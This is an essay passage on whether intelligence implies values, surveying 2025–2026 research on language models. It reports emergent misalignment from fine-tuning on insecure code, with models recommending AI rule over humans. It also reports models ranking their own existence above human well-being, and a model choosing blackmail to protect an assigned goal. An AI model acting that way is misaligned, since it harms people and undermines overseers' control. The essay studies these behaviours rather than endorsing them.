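Researchers can copy a language model, change one copy slightly and compare the two, which nobody can do with a person. These experiments are evidence about the minds that current training produces, not about which minds are possible. Even so, a single model that understood the laws of physics and placed no final value on them would be enough to answer question 1 with a yes, at least for its level of understanding. Such a case is hard to establish because many combinations of wants and planning can explain the same behavior.

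The experiments bear more directly on the weak reading of question 3, whether recognition tends to produce valuing in some kinds of mind. Even here, a pattern may come from the training method. A program that learns the computer game Minecraft by trial and error is very unlikely to finish the game by accident, so it will almost never finish if only finishing earns a reward. Its trainers do better to reward it for exploring and collecting materials. If all the best players ended up exploring for its own sake, we would have learned what this method can teach. A designer who understood intelligence better might not need to reward exploration, so such results can't settle strong orthogonality.

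### Narrow training and broad changes of conduct

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. In each example, a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies unsafe code without mentioning the danger. The researchers then asked the model about things unrelated to code, such as what it would wish for. On eight such questions, about one answer in five was *misaligned*, meaning that it went against what the developers wanted, for instance by recommending that AIs rule over humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. In a control experiment, the users asked for equally unsafe code for a computer security class, and the effect almost disappeared.

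GPT-4o could already write unsafe code, so the fine-tuning taught it almost nothing about the world, but it changed the model's conduct far outside programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports the same effect across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, even when the training adjusts only a single rank-1 adapter, about the smallest add-on that can change how a network processes text. We would expect roughly this if a model's conduct can vary while its knowledge stays the same.

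To establish that, however, researchers have to measure knowledge as well as conduct. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that the usual misalignment score changes substantially depending on which judge and threshold are used to rate the same answers, and that it doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. A model that has become worse at everything may also give more bad advice. The paper's proposed benchmark therefore covers eight kinds of misaligned behavior, pairs each harmful training set with a harmless one of the same type, and reports ability and coherence as well as misalignment.

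Researchers also disagree about what changes in these models. A popular explanation is that the model takes on an evil character. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues that the change is much more local, and strongest on prompts similar to the training data. A network represents each prompt as a long list of numbers, its *activations*, and similar prompts get similar lists. Before any harmful training, the researchers measured how far the activations for each of 822 test prompts lay from the average for the training prompts. After the training, they had another model rate how evil the answers were on a scale from 0 to 100. Prompts closer to the training data tended to get more evil answers. The average correlation between distance and rating was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training set, compared with −0.07 before the training.

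The figure of −0.73 overstates how well anyone could predict a single answer, because it describes averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, measured at the network layer where the relationship was strongest. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that a model's activations before narrow fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterward.

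Li and colleagues then rewrote training sets in a different format without changing their content. Bad medical advice became the output of a computer program, for example, and unsafe code became friendly advice. Misalignment fell by an average of 52.5 percent. They also extracted the direction in each fine-tuned model's activations that separated misaligned answers from aligned ones. The directions were very similar for a model trained on bad medical advice and one trained on unpopular tastes in art and music (0.80, where 1 means identical). When the tastes came in the form of code, the similarity was −0.12. In one test, removing the direction taken from an unsafe-code model made a medical-advice model more misaligned.

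The effect is fragile in other ways. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained one model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first the model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples and to resist further corruption. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and they could misalign the model again. The misaligned model gave harmful answers to innocent questions, but its compliance with harmful requests hardly changed on a standard test.

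An agent whose final goal was to do harm would presumably pursue it in any format and welcome harmful requests, so these models have probably not adopted such a goal. They have acquired something closer to a set of habits, which spread to situations the model already represented as similar to those in which it learned them. A model's knowledge of which situations are alike therefore affects how far a change in conduct spreads, but it doesn't determine whether the change is for better or worse.

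### Whether models have preferences of their own

Conduct is only indirect evidence of values. A more direct method is to ask a model to choose. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 language models pairs of these outcomes and asked which state of the world each model would prefer. They put every pair in both orders and repeated the questions, which gave them a probability for each preference. Then they looked for utilities that would explain the probabilities, using the formula

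P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is the average utility of an outcome, σ² is its variance from one occasion to the next, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If the parrot has an average utility of 1, another outcome has 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot 84 percent of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. Larger models were also more decisive and rarely had circular preferences, such as preferring x to y, y to z, and z to x. An agent that settled each comparison by tossing a coin would have circular preferences in a quarter of all groups of three outcomes, but the largest models had them in less than 1 percent. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that values emerge in language models "in a meaningful sense", including some that nobody intended, such as placing the model's own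 existence above human well-being.

If coherent values came automatically with greater ability, that would support Taylor's claim that more intelligent agents have more coherent goals. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that it is easy to fit utilities to a fixed set of choices and harder to show that the choices express a stable value. For example, a model that prefers saving one species of frog to opening a museum should also prefer saving ten species to opening the museum. The paper tests this with 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome from least to most desirable, and compares every version with 30 unrelated outcomes. A model passes a comparison if its preference for the ladder's outcome never falls as the outcome gets better.

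On average, 16 model configurations passed 59.5 percent of the time. The models could tell the steps apart, because they picked the better of two versions 97 percent of the time when they saw them side by side. Size didn't reliably help, while letting a model reason before answering helped a good deal in the GPT-5.4 family:

| Model, from smallest to largest | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
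|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict, since one small dip anywhere on a ladder counts as a failure, and curves that never fall fitted most of the data closely. It is also too easy in one way, because a model passes if its preference doesn't change at all from the worst version to the best. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1 percent, but the smallest share of ladders with a statistically reliable upward trend. Part of its score may come from choices that barely changed with how much was at stake.

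Both sets of results can be true, because current models seem to have rough rankings of outcomes. The 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering* are mostly very different from each other, so a rough ranking is enough to avoid circular preferences among them. Neighboring steps on a ladder are close together, so comparing them reveals errors that don't show up when the outcomes are very different.

The action-based theory of desire requires a readiness to act, so on that theory a ranking alone is not a goal. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested for this readiness. They first worked out the preferences of seven models in the usual way, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4 percent of the choices set aside for checking. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations. Each prompt described a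 competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. Sometimes the model had ranked that outcome high and sometimes low. A panel of other models compared the entries without knowing about the prizes.

Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The models could have written better entries, since they won 76.8 percent of the time when the prompt urged them to try hard. Telling a model that it was "world-class" at the task, rather than skilled, also helped. The models did respond to some prizes. When the sponsor would fund something plainly harmful, their entries won only 40.5 percent of the time against entries with no prize.

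The more natural reading of these results is that a model's answers to "which would you prefer?" can be orderly and predictable without expressing anything the model will work for. If so, it would be a mistake to infer from such answers that a model places final value on the things it ranks highest. Another possibility is that the models didn't believe in the sponsor, but they wrote worse for harmful sponsors, which suggests that they took those sponsors seriously or at least reacted to the description of harm.

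Preferences carry over into action in some settings. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, gave the model Qwen2.5-32B conflicts in which it could keep a goal only by doing something harmful, such as blackmail. They used separate questions to estimate how important the model rated each goal and how serious it rated each harm. Adding the two together explained over half of the variation in how it resolved conflicts left out of the fitting. The model's one-word choices also predicted almost perfectly what it then did with its software tools.

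They also show that a low rate of harmful actions can be misleading. The rate is the share of runs in which the model resolves the conflict, multiplied by the share of those runs in which it chooses harm. If a model resolves the conflict in 20 percent of runs and chooses harm in 30 percent of those, it acts harmfully in only 6 percent of runs, but mainly because it seldom reaches a decision. In their simulated office, where the model had to read its mail to discover the conflict, low rates came mostly from runs in which the model made no decision, not from refusals.

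People assigned the goals in these experiments, so the results fit Heylighen's view that language models pursue goals that come from us. The experiments don't show what Qwen would pursue if nobody gave it anything to do. The sand-counter, by contrast, would return to the beach without any prompt.

### Values that distort knowledge

AIXI's formula represents probabilities and utilities separately. A language model has no such division, and two recent studies found that its evaluations can affect its factual estimates.

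Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, asked whether models distinguish different kinds of good. They began with 17 sentences about actions that ranged from very wrong, such as selling fake cancer medicine, to very admirable, such as donating a kidney to a stranger. They wrote four versions of each sentence, with increasing numbers of grammatical mistakes. In a second set, they left the grammar alone and added an irrelevant object, such as a cheap or an expensive watch. Good and bad deeds were therefore equally likely to come with bad grammar or an expensive watch.

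People kept morality, grammar and economic value separate. Their moral ratings were almost unrelated to their grammar ratings and to the real prices of the objects, with a correlation of .05 in both cases. Many models mixed the dimensions up. In Qwen2.5 7B, a fairly small model, ratings of economic value had a correlation of .73 with moral ratings and tracked the actual prices much less closely. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, it gave −3.77 to a grammatically perfect sentence about abandoning one's children and 9.29 to one about paying for clean water. The large closed models mostly avoided the error with grammar, but in GPT-5.4 Nano, a small closed model, morality still influenced price estimates.

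The correlation with grammar remained when the researchers adjusted for how surprising each sentence was to the model, so it can't be explained by the rarity alone of wicked and ungrammatical sentences. They suspect that the cause is the word "good", which people use for deeds, meals and sentences. Base models showed the same overlap in their activations, so a model can learn it just from predicting text.

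This shows that models learn knowledge and values from the same sentences and store them close together, which partly supports Heylighen's claim that models absorb the two together. But Cho and colleagues also located the direction in a model's activations that corresponds to morality, and when they reversed the activations along it, the model's price estimates improved. At best, their correlation with real prices rose from .20 to .55. Grammar ratings also improved, though both results depended on the layer where the researchers intervened. If a mind needed its sense of right and wrong to understand prices, interfering with that sense should have made its estimates worse, but here the moral information had been making them less accurate.

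The models mixed up *representations* of value. Rating a kidney donation as admirable means recognizing that people admire it, which a model could do without wanting anyone to donate a kidney. The overlap is between two things the model recognizes, and it would link recognizing to valuing only if the moral direction also guided what the model pursued. Cho and colleagues suggest that it may. They propose that the effects of harmful fine-tuning could spread from code to conversation because the model already stores different kinds of badness close together, and they plan to test this.

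The second study, *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026), paired each of 120 base models with an *aligned* version, which developers had trained further to give responses that people approve of. It tested how well both versions predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in games lasting several rounds, such as whether to accept an offer or to cooperate with a partner who had just cheated. The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons.

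The result reversed for simpler decisions. Aligned models did better about four times as often in games with a single round, and about twice as often when people chose between lotteries. They also did better in the first round of the long games, before the players had any history. Shapira and colleagues explain the pattern by the difference between what people endorse and what they do. In a long game people bluff, bear grudges and retaliate, but a model that has learned to produce fair and reasonable responses predicts that people will behave that way too.

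Even when the prompt asked explicitly what a human would do, base models predicted better than aligned models in 105 of 108 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation. This suggests that the aligned models did worse not simply because they were answering for themselves. A change meant to improve the models' conduct had made their predictions about people less accurate. The knowledge may survive somewhere in the aligned models' networks, since the researchers looked only at the probabilities they gave to the next word.

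These findings give reason to doubt that anyone can change a current model's values and leave its beliefs exactly as they were, but they aren't evidence against the possibility of the sand-counter. In both studies, the mixture of values and beliefs made the model less accurate, so a designer who wanted a better predictor would have a reason to separate them.

### Whether models converge on one picture of the world

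*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Minyoung Huh and colleagues, proposes that models grow more alike as they become more capable, and that models trained on different data, even on pictures and on text, are approaching the same representation of reality. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains the idea behind the name, which is that images, texts and sounds are partial views of one underlying world, like the shadows in Plato's cave, and that a good enough learner should work out what casts them.

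Two networks can use different numbers to represent the same thing, so researchers compare which things each network represents as similar. Suppose we show one model photographs of 1,000 scenes and give another model the captions. For each scene, we list the ten other scenes that each model represents as most similar to it. If the two lists for a scene share four entries, the overlap is 0.4, whereas by chance it would be about 0.01. Huh and colleagues found that such agreement grows as models improve.

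*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* and several other papers from 2026 examine how much of this similarity is real. Larger networks can get higher similarity scores merely because they are larger, so *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compared the scores with those obtained after shuffling which item goes with which. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) recounts that the growth in overall similarity largely disappeared after this correction, but agreement about which items are close neighbors still clearly increased with size. For example, larger models more consistently place a ferry near a fishing boat, but they don't become much more consistent about how close the two are.

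In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that many of the tests disagree because they measure different things. Neighbor overlap, for instance, falls sharply on larger sets of items. The ten nearest items out of a million are far more alike than the ten nearest out of a thousand, so the larger test requires much finer agreement. Some researchers have instead taken the drop as evidence that models share only a coarse picture of the world.

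*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) is more skeptical. On a common measure of overall similarity, untrained networks with random settings scored 0.864, while trained models scored only 0.612. The paper concludes that much of the similarity comes from the shared design of the networks, and that models which represent their inputs alike can still reason differently. This is one of the measures on which similarity largely stopped growing with model size after the correction for chance, so the exact numbers deserve some caution. Still, the result is a reason not to treat any high score as a sign that two models have discovered the same truth. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that models may converge on the same statistics without those statistics representing reality.

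Even the modest finding about neighbors raises the question of whether values converge in the same way. *Utility Engineering* reports some "utility convergence," meaning that more capable models have more similar utilities. If this holds up, does it count against orthogonality?

Agreement among language models about values would suggest that learning about the world leads to those values if the models had only the world in common. But they also learn from much the same text, and their developers train them toward similar ideals of a helpful assistant. Agreement about facts and agreement about values can therefore have different explanations. If a model had odd ideas about ferries, it would make bad predictions, and training would correct it no matter who had written the text. A model that ranked parrots above people would be corrected only through the influence of the people who wrote its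 text and trained it.

The results of Ajayi and colleagues fit the second explanation. Models with reasoning passed the ladder test 89 percent of the time on questions about saving lives and species, but only 39 percent on personal freedom and 43 percent on religion. People mostly agree that saving more lives is better, but they disagree widely about religion and freedom. The researchers suggest that the models may be faithfully reproducing the contradictions in their training data. If so, agreement among models about values partly reflects what people value. Human values are a fact about the world, so we should expect good predictors to converge on what those values are, whether or not they come to share them.

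Emergent misalignment is also evidence that models with similar knowledge of the world can behave differently. The misaligned model is nearly identical to the original, differing by a short course of training and in some cases by one tiny adapter, yet it recommends that AIs rule over humans. Comparing models that had learned the same physics from writers with very different ideas of what matters would be more informative. If those models still came to value the same things, shared text could not explain why.

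### What models do with questions about themselves

None of these experiments is about the deepest facts a model might recognize, such as what it is and how it works. Anthropic made a striking observation on that subject before releasing its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when it let two copies of the model talk to each other with no task. *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* reports that in 90 to 100 percent of the conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They usually went on to thank each other profusely and then to discuss spiritual themes, and often ended in strings of symbols or in silence.

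Anthropic counted words in 200 of these conversations, each 30 turns long. "Consciousness" appeared in all of them, about 96 times on average, and "eternal" in 99.5 percent, about 54 times on average. Even in tests that gave the model a task or a role, sometimes a harmful one, about 13 percent of conversations reached the same state within 50 turns. Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and says it did not intentionally train the model to behave this way.

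Left alone with the deepest questions about itself, Claude Opus 4 apparently responds with reverence, whereas the sand-counter would have gone back to counting sand. These questions mattered to Claude Opus 4 at least as objects of attention, in the sense introduced at the start, since it kept returning to them. The 13 percent are somewhat better evidence of valuing than the free conversations, because in those cases the model drifted away from a task.

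But the model may simply have been writing what a human author would write. Stories in which two machines talk alone tend to be about what it is like to be a machine, and a dialogue that has turned to oneness and gratitude rarely returns to practical subjects. The setup would also magnify any slight tendency, because each copy responds warmly to the other's last message. If each reply were only 10 percent more effusive than the one before, the conversation would be about 17 times as effusive after 30 turns, even if neither copy had that as a goal. The figures also describe a single model from 2025, and a later model with different training might talk about something else.

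Whether the model knew anything about the answers to these questions is separate from whether it valued the questions. People have written so much about machine consciousness that a model can discuss its inner life fluently without consulting it. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, found a way around this problem in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded the pattern of activations associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. He told the model that he might be injecting a thought and asked whether it noticed one.

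Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the experiments, detected the injection and named the concept about 20 percent of the time under the best conditions. It almost never reported an injection when Lindsey had injected nothing. The model could not have learned from text which pattern he had chosen, so its correct answers must have depended on its own internal state. In those cases, it recognized a fact about itself.

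In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's own reply and asked whether it had meant to say it. Normally the model responded that the word was an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" into its earlier activations, it more often responded that the word was intentional and made up a reason for it. So the model seems to have judged whether it meant the word by checking its earlier activations.

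Lindsey's method separates self-knowledge from imitation, but it doesn't show whether a model values anything, because a model could report an injected thought and be indifferent to it. In the conversations between copies, the models seem to value the exchange, but they didn't have to give up anything to continue. A better test would make them work for the conversation. In Zhou and Ackerman's design, for example, the prize for the best essay could be an hour of conversation about consciousness with another copy. If the essays improved for that prize but not for an hour of conversation about spreadsheets, even when the prompt didn't resemble a story about machines, imitation would be a much less convincing explanation.
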